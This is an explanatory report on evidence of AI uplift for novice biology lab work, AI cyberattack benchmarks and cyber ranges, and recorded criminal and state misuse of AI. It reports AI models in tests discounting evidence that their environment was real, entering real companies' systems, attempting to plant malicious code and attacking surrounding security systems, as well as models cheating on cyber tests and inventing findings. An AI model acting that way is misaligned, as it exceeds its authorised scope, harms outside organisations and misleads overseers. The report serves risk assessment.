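In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger experiment with physical lab work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to a group that could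 use only the internet. The developers' safety filters were off, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the results.

Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials to request. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The team registered its main measure of success before the study began, so it couldn't switch afterwards to one that gave better results.

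The experiment's tasks stand in for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that can't reproduce by itself, which makes it safer to study. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
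| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five without AI and four with it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict the result, including virologists, biosecurity experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting. The result surprised almost all of them. Their median prediction was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and may have forgotten how hard it is to start the work they do every day. After learning the result, the forecasters slightly lowered their median estimate of the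 risk of a large human-caused outbreak. They expected a success rate of only 7% with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no effect"

With only nine successes in total, luck matters a great deal. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8% and put it ahead. The measured risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore reasonably consistent with AI cutting the chance of success by about three quarters, making no difference, or multiplying it by about two and a half.

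Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants by assuming that about 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

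Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. Its best estimate is that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. For the three core tasks together, the best estimate is 1.32. This analysis wasn't part of the original plan, so it deserves less weight, but several versions of the model gave similar answers. Amodei's view was that mid-2025 models were perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success. The 95% range includes a doubling but not a tripling, at least for beginners doing these tasks.

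Beginners with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group completed the step than of the group without AI. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. They largely repeat each other, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four. A calculation that accounts for the order of the steps puts the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

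The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with AI grew cells successfully, compared with 63% of those without. This difference is statistically significant, but Hong and colleagues tested many differences, some of which would look significant by chance.

So while the trial is poor evidence against a modest effect, it is fairly good evidence against a huge one. If mid-2025 models had turned most beginners into competent laboratory workers, the difference would have been hard to miss.

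Conditions in the trial were easier than an attacker's in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project. But they couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks. An attacker might also be more determined than a paid volunteer.

A very small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, suggested a benefit from AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten employees with no laboratory experience could make common bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still have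 a lead at least this large about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Specialists also helped people who got stuck, which makes the effect of AI harder to isolate.

In early sessions, the Los Alamos team watched people use a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, which repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The text-only version avoided this mistake, but some people found that reading its long answers slowed their work.

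### Wrong advice

The Active Site result has two obvious explanations. Beginners may have lacked manual skill, which a chatbot can't easily supply, or the chatbots may have given them bad advice. To find out, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and RAND.

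They concentrated on the DNA task, the only one at which the AI group had done worse. Before any manual work, participants had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely at a computer. In the original data, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task, so most of the others seemed to have failed during the manual work.

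The notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested several materials at once, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong materials and another four chose the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Counting only those 29 people raises the success rate for the manual part from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29).

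The 41% is probably too high for everyone. People who chose the right materials may also have been more careful at the bench, so the other 31 might have done worse even with a good plan. The reanalysis also covers only part of one task. Still, it shows that many people failed before their manual skill mattered. Bad advice may help explain why the AI group did no better than the internet group on this task, since the models' mistakes could have cancelled out their help.

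Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. This seems likely, and it is the main reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models. It is hard to guess how much more uplift a trial would find, because inexperienced people would still have to carry out the better advice.

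Many participants also used the models poorly. All of them had a four-hour introduction to chatbots, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, which might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used AI more heavily were no better at growing cells than those who used it less. As the weeks passed, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped. More practice with the models might correct these problems, which better models won't fix entirely.

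### How much depends on practice

Much of the debate about these results concerns tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. If biology depends heavily on it, even a perfect chatbot would give a beginner limited help. Romero-Severson and colleagues think that untrained people are usually held back more by a lack of skill than by a lack of knowledge.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They work at SecureBio and draw on its scientists' combined laboratory experience of about 60 years. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure in the right order and on time takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to unfamiliar equipment, or to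 diagnose a failure that nobody has documented, can take years.

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement of this last kind is a real barrier, but they worry that the simplest forms of biological misuse may not require it. If so, governments are relying on a barrier that protects them only against the more difficult forms. As evidence that ordinary people can learn the basics, the researchers cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that US institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who each year enter iGEM, an international competition in engineering organisms.

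Those students have teachers, though, and usually work with procedures that someone else has already tested. The Active Site trial is a better guide to what people can do alone, and its results partly support each side. More than half of the beginners learned to grow human cells using only the internet, a task that many experts had thought depended on tacit knowledge. But more than 80% failed at each of the other two core tasks. For the DNA task, the reanalysis suggests that a good part of the difficulty was knowing what to do, which is the part AI can help with.

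The weakest part of Jia and colleagues' argument is the claim that the simplest misuse needs only basic skills. It may well be true, but researchers can't responsibly test it in public. Experiments on harmless substitutes can show how quickly people learn particular techniques, but not which techniques would be enough for a real attack.

### Beginners or experts

The laboratory trials described above all tested beginners, who may be the wrong people to watch. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they can probably make use of a better model sooner. If governments wait for a trial in which beginners succeed, they may learn of the danger long after trained people could use the models to cause harm. Many other people fall between these groups, such as those with a biology degree who lack one particular skill. A single good answer might help them more than eight weeks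 of general advice would help someone with no training in biology.

The argument for watching beginners is that there are so many of them. Experts are few, and some could already do serious harm without AI. Suppose that 1,000 beginners and five experts would attempt an attack, and that AI raises each beginner's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.03% and each expert's from 5% to 10%. The beginners would then add 0.2 to the expected number of successful attacks, and the experts would add 0.25. If there were 2,000 beginners, they would add 0.4, more than the experts. Nobody knows the real numbers, and an expert's attack might also be much more destructive.

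Trained people at least sometimes seek help from AI that worries developers. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support the development of biological weapons, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

Measuring how much AI helps experts is difficult. A co-author of the Active Site trial, writing for METR, expects experts to be harder to recruit than students, and success to be harder to define when the task is original research. The work would also need closer supervision, because participants could produce something dangerous. The same author wants researchers to start pilot studies now, since they will need several attempts to get the design right.

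Developers have begun with exercises on paper. In one virology exercise (*Section 2*), participants who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those who used the earlier Opus 4.6. A plan with four critical errors would presumably still fail unless someone noticed and corrected them.

### How developers have used the results

According to the international report by Bengio and colleagues, several developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that new models would help beginners make biological weapons. One of those models was Claude Opus 4. In Anthropic's tests, people with little expertise used it to plan how they might acquire a biological weapon, and it gave them notable uplift. According to Zhang and colleagues, this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections. They also note that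 some earlier uplift trials had only eight to ten participants, so developers were acting on limited evidence.

OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create a biological or chemical threat. According to the technology site BGR, OpenAI still placed o3 below that level in June 2025, although o3 had already outscored nearly all the virologists on a written test. OpenAI evidently didn't consider a high test score sufficient proof of danger.

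Trials take so long that it makes sense to act before they provide proof. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR's post proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker written tests for each model in between. It also recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good filters can take months to develop.

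Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new one. By 2026, Anthropic was treating its strongest models as having reached CB-1. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, its assessments therefore now focus on whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work.

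Anthropic has found the second threshold harder to judge as its models improve. In June 2026, it placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, again with some uncertainty.

Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5.2, released in November, helped with research on viruses that infect bacteria and on rare-earth metals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with an estimate of 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored more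 than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. The results are estimates and opinions, and no group worked without AI for comparison, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would have changed its mind. He also doubts that this kind of test will detect a dangerous model in advance. The first problem is easier to fix, because if a company states beforehand which result would trigger stricter safeguards, outsiders can check whether it keeps its word.

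Safeguards also hinder legitimate researchers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company offers its strongest model in two versions. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos. In August 2026 Anthropic reduced the biology blocks on an earlier version of Fable by about 85%, because they were stopping too many harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

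Anthropic can tighten those safeguards again if a new trial gives worrying results. METR's proposal for regular trials depends on this ability, since a company would release a model first and accept a somewhat higher risk for the few months until the next trial. With an open-weight model, a late trial could only help defenders learn what to prepare for.

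## Tests of how well AI finds and exploits software flaws

Testing a model's hacking ability is easier than testing how much it helps people in a laboratory. Hacking happens entirely on a computer, so testers can let the model do all the work, and software can often check whether it succeeded. That makes it practical to repeat the tests for every important new model. But most of these tests don't measure uplift directly, because they measure what a model can do alone instead of comparing people with and without AI, as the biology trials did.

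### Puzzles

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text (the flag). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, began using them early. These challenges are easy to grade automatically, as *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains. No model could solve AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

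To track progress, AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each puzzle, then works out the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated time for this length to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The length would grow almost threefold in a year at the earlier rate and nearly sixfold at the later one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

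The exact rate is uncertain, partly because only six of the puzzles would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI restricted how much text it could process. The puzzles were therefore too easy to measure how much better a stronger model was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the same problem with other tests from that period, which may have hidden Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 in writing exploits.

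Puzzles are also artificial, because each one tests a single skill in a small system that contains a flaw for the model to find.

### Turning real flaws into exploits

Exploit benchmarks use real flaws that software makers have already fixed. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. It gives each model the patch, which shows roughly where the flaw is, and grades the model on 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code.

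The eight publicly available models tested could nearly always reach the faulty code, and several could often make V8 crash. Of these, only GPT-5.5 gained full control, for a single flaw and with the help of OpenAI's own software for coding agents. Mythos Preview, which wasn't public, gained full control for 18 of the 41 flaws. The difference matters a lot in practice because a crash is often just a nuisance, while an intruder with full control can start stealing data or attacking the rest of the computer.

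*ExploitGym*, a larger benchmark by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, contains 898 flaws from ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, models received an input that triggers it and had two hours to turn that input into a working exploit. With standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%). Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only that February, exploited 15. Success rates were much lower with the defences on, but not zero.

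Even these figures leave out some successes that would be just as useful to an attacker. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, report that Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 69 of them by some route other than the flaw that Wang and colleagues had assigned.

Lee and Brumley acknowledge that their benchmark omits some difficulties of a real attack. An exploit that works in the test might fail on a machine whose exact software version the attacker doesn't know. The attacker would also have to hide from security software and keep access after getting in. Both benchmarks start from a known flaw, so neither measures how well a model finds new ones.

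### Simulated attacks on whole networks

Breaking into an organisation can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI tests whether models can do this using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks containing vulnerabilities. One of its two ranges, "The Last Ones", represents a company's network. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

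In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower. In May, AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, the first model to complete both ranges. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The improvement came from further work on the same model, so a test result can be out of date before the next model comes out.

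Ten attempts are too few to establish whether GPT-5.5 was worse than the first version of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and in three according to AISI's later figures. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The results show that both models could sometimes finish an attack that no model had finished before April.

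The ranges are easier than most real targets because no security team responds to the intrusion and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, and it plans to add active defenders to future ranges.

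### The models of late 2026

By September 2026, some of these tests had also become too easy for the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores for the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, a security company, tested both models on its own challenges and published the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
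| OpenAI's version of it, with flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Irregular: attacks on real, current products | 15% | 38% |
| Irregular: long attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Anthropic's models improved too. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, also from September, did much better than its Opus 5 on both exploit benchmarks.

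The second row of the table shows why a perfect score should be read with caution. People have published exploits for many old flaws, and these may have been in a model's training data. OpenAI therefore collected 20 serious V8 flaws from the previous three months, and both models did far worse on them. The newer flaws may be harder, but GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell so steeply that its result on the old ones probably overstated its ability. Astra's 39% is a better guide to how well it could exploit a flaw that has just become public.

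Memorization can't explain all of the model's successes. Cheng and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview on 12 flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The flaws became known only after the model's training data ended. It exploited all 12, taking $35 million in simulation.

Models can also raise their scores by cheating, for example by finding a shortcut that the testers didn't intend. AISI's *Blog* reports cheating in all of the institute's cyber tests.

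Irregular's tests on current products come closest to a real search for flaws, because nobody planted a flaw or told the model where to look. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and found several zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker), including one in a widely used database system. It solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

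OpenAI's own assessment is more alarming than Irregular's. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes expert-led tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working exploits from them. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. The two accounts are hard to fully reconcile. Irregular and OpenAI may mean different things by "hardened", and one of the browser's main protections was off in the attack that Irregular describes. At the least, it is no longer clear that well-protected software is safe from attacks by AI.

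Astra succeeded only about half the time on Irregular's short challenges in evading detection, barely more often than its predecessor, though it did well on Irregular's other short challenges. If that result holds up in larger tests, good monitoring may be more useful to a company than the exploit-writing scores suggest.

Most of these results also come from models tested with their safeguards off, to measure their full ability. When Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's usual filters on, the filters blocked every exploit attempt by GPT-5.5. OpenAI's public version of Astra refuses to write exploits even for known flaws. Test scores therefore better reflect what someone with special access or stolen weights could do than what an ordinary customer could do.

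### A broken signature scheme

AI has also found a serious weakness in a design that experts had been examining for years. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check, for instance, that a software update comes from its maker. It was designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

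If a key was supposed to require 2^128 attempts to break, halving its strength reduces that to about 2^64, which is roughly 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

Nobody had deployed HAWK yet, so this was about the best time to find the weakness. If a hostile government had found it first and kept it secret, banks and software companies might have spent years adopting a broken standard.

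### Accidents during testing

In 2026, several models undergoing cyber tests entered real companies' systems. Anthropic disclosed four such cases and examined them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. Agents working on ExploitGym compromised another organisation's systems in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident.

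AISI also had an incident, during an exercise in which it had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise. In ten of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that several cases had come close to causing it.

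These incidents were testing accidents, not misuse, since nobody was using the models to harm those organisations. They provide some of the evidence missing from tests on ranges, because the companies' systems were real and no tester had prepared them for the model. However, they provide little evidence of how often a model would succeed against an attacker's chosen target.

The developers have since tried to make such accidents less likely. OpenAI built a test in which a model can attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the attack in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. But in other simulations, AISI found that Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Testers would be unwise to rely on the model's good behaviour to keep a test contained.

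### Who gains from the same skill

Higher scores don't show whether attackers or defenders gain more, because both need the same skill. AISI used frontier models to examine a copy of its own research platform and found a previously unknown weakness that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. An attacker with the same models could have looked for the same weakness.

Defenders have some advantages over attackers. They can search a program for flaws before releasing it, and they have its source code, the readable version that programmers write. Attackers often have only the finished program, which is much harder to understand, although anyone can read the source code of open-source software. AI is reducing the advantage of having the source code. On a test of working out how software functions without it, Astra solved 88% of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 56% for GPT-5.6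 Sol.

It also matters who searches first. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and its maker uses AI to find and fix 90 of them. If an attacker's model would independently find 90 of the original 100, about nine of those will be flaws the maker missed. But if both sides use the same model, they will probably find mostly the same flaws, and an attacker who starts later will find far fewer that are still unfixed. This is a good reason to give defenders a new model before anyone else, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing.

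Attackers have the advantage once a patch is out, because it reveals where the flaw was and anyone who hasn't installed it is still exposed. ExploitBench closely resembles this situation because it gives models the patch. GPT-5.5's one complete success cost $17.80 in model use. If a company has patched 990 of its 1,000 machines, an intruder can still attack the other ten, and AI can check for them cheaply.

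### What earlier bug-finding tools suggest

Narayanan and Kapoor saw fuzzers as a hopeful precedent for defenders. Fuzzers are programs that feed huge numbers of unusual inputs to other software until something breaks, and attackers can use them too. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzzers continuously on important open-source projects, and more than half of the flaws in ExploitGym come from projects it covers.

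The comparison's weakness is that fuzzers automate only the easier half of an attacker's work, which is finding an input that makes a program crash. That is often enough for a defender to start repairing the program, so fuzzers have saved defenders a lot of work. An attacker still has to turn the crash into an exploit, which is harder and which few people know how to do. Wang and colleagues note that earlier attempts to automate this step worked only under restrictive conditions, such as with certain defences disabled.

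AI can now do much of that step too. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, expect that writing exploits will require "dramatically less specialist expertise" as models like Mythos Preview become widely available. Anthropic has an interest in making its models sound powerful, but results from the two academic benchmarks also support this expectation.

Defenders can also benefit from automated exploit writing. A large software company may receive more bug reports than it can handle, and Lee and Brumley suggest that it could prioritise those that a model can turn into a serious attack. This is useful, but the company can repair a flaw without an exploit, while an attacker needs one. Automating exploit writing therefore probably helps attackers more than fuzzing did, at least until organisations install patches much faster.

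### When a cyberattack becomes a catastrophe

Most cyberattacks cost money or expose private data. To become a catastrophe, an attack would have to deprive a great many people of something they need to survive, and for longer than emergency supplies last. Electricity is the most obvious example, because water pumps, hospitals, telephones and fuel stations all depend on it. An attack that damages machinery would be especially serious, because replacing a large transformer can take many months, while engineers can restore data from a backup in hours or days.

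Reaching this scale would be difficult because an attacker would have to disable many utilities at about the same time, and they don't all use the same equipment. AI could help by adapting an attack to each utility, which would otherwise require a large team of specialists. None of the tests described here directly measures AI's ability to do this.

Cooling Tower is the most relevant test. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI warned that this did not mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary computers. The newer version's successes in May show that models can sometimes carry out an entire attack on a small simulated industrial system.

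A real plant would have staff who notice that something is wrong and may be able to run the equipment by hand. It might also have old or unusual machinery that the model has never encountered. But intruders may be able to reach industrial equipment through a company's ordinary computers, as in Cooling Tower, and models have improved most clearly at attacking those computers. OpenAI's published evidence for the "Critical" rating also concerns browsers and operating systems, not power stations or waterworks.

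An attacker could endanger hospital patients without touching any industrial equipment, because hospitals need ordinary computers to find patients' records, order medicines and read scans. For a hospital with weak defences, The Last Ones is therefore a closer comparison than Cooling Tower.

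## Recorded misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological research

In 2025, a criminal used an AI agent for extortion, and the targets included healthcare organisations. Cases like this show what attackers have done with AI outside tests, against real victims who could notice and respond. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies, which learn about misuse by monitoring their own services.

### How developers find misuse

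Anthropic uses classifiers (automated tools that flag suspicious requests) and a team of investigators to detect malicious users. If it concludes that someone has broken its rules, it bans the account and may share what it learned with the authorities or other companies.

The public hears about only some of these users, because a company can report only the misuse of its own models that it notices, and it may choose not to publish a case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel, and says they aren't typical. Published cases are therefore probably more dramatic than most misuse. They may also overrepresent careless attackers, since careful ones are harder to catch.

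No company can see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. One defence researcher in the September report ran a private model alongside Claude, so Anthropic saw only part of the work. Companies also can't review conversations they don't keep, and Anthropic now argues that access to advanced biology should require some data retention.

These blind spots make trends hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 attackers use AI, 200 of them use one company's models, and the company detects 50. If stricter safeguards then drive 100 of the 200 to open-weight models, the company will detect about 25 at the same detection rate. The misuse it records will fall by half, although 1,000 attackers are still using AI.

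### Extortion and espionage in 2025

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), published that August, describes the extortion case. The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations, including emergency services and religious institutions. The Japan Times (2025) reported ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000, and Anthropic says some were higher.

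In an extortion operation that a person directed throughout, Claude helped break into networks and decided which data to steal. It then studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the threats.

Another criminal in the same report had only basic coding skills but sold other criminals ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic believes this person couldn't have made the software work without Claude. If so, this is a clear case of uplift for someone with little skill. But Anthropic based its judgement on the person's conversations with Claude, and nobody saw them try without it.

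Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described a much more automated operation, which Anthropic attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work, including finding weaknesses, breaking in and sorting the stolen data by its value to intelligence agencies. People built the system that directed Claude, chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as exploiting the weaknesses Claude had found and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

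If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results. The percentage also doesn't show whether the group could have broken into the same organisations without AI, given more time.

Some security specialists doubted the account. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describes disagreement over how autonomous the operation was. The Stack reported complaints that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. One consultant called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Anthropic also had to correct its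 claim that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second". Claude had made thousands of requests, often several per second.

The missing indicators were a serious weakness, because outsiders could not verify most of Anthropic's account. Anthropic published indicators for several of its 2026 cases. They can help confirm that an intrusion happened, but only Anthropic's logs show how much of it Claude carried out.

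### A year of banned accounts

Individual cases can't show how attackers usually use AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) instead examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so they are neither all the banned accounts nor a random sample of them.

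Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop tools, mainly malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a victim's network after getting in. Anthropic scored each account's risk out of 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential harm. Those 54 accounts averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for all 832.

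The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think AI is making more dangerous operations easier, but they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Better detection could explain the whole rise if Anthropic had become about two and a half times as good at catching riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones. A more capable model might also raise the risk scores, which include how much the model could help.

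The skill users showed correlated only weakly with the rest of their score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect match). Guru and colleagues conclude that skill is a poor guide to how much someone gains from AI. They may be right, but Claude graded the users' skill from their requests, and errors in those grades would also weaken the correlation.

The group behind the November 2025 campaign received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. The group stood out because it had built a system around Claude that let the model continue from one stage of an attack to the next without waiting for instructions.

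### The cyber cases of September 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic was finding similar systems among criminals and activists as well as spies. Its report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including these five:

| Attackers | Scale | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Built and adapted attack tools, carried out parts of the break-ins, sorted stolen data | Chose each target and adjusted the automated system |
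| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft group | Several companies and, through one of them, thousands of its business customers | Nearly all the work in one of the thefts | Set general goals and demanded payment |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two university students | About 50 organisations | Searched for unknown software flaws and collected information, often unattended | Built the system and took part in break-ins |
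| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days | Looked for weaknesses and tested them | Chose the targets and set the aim |
| French-speaking political activist working alone | 42 targets, at least 14 of them breached | Helped write an exploit, examined targets, built a search site for stolen personal data | Chose the targets and published the data |

The activist's case is the most relevant to the spread of dangerous abilities, because one person attacked dozens of political and media organisations and built a site for looking up a movement's supporters by name. Anthropic argues that campaigns like these would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Its evidence for how much AI has reduced that requirement is weaker, because it does not compare these attackers with similar ones who lacked AI. ShinyHunters, for instance, was already known for very large thefts,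 so some of the breaches attributed to its affiliates might have happened without AI.

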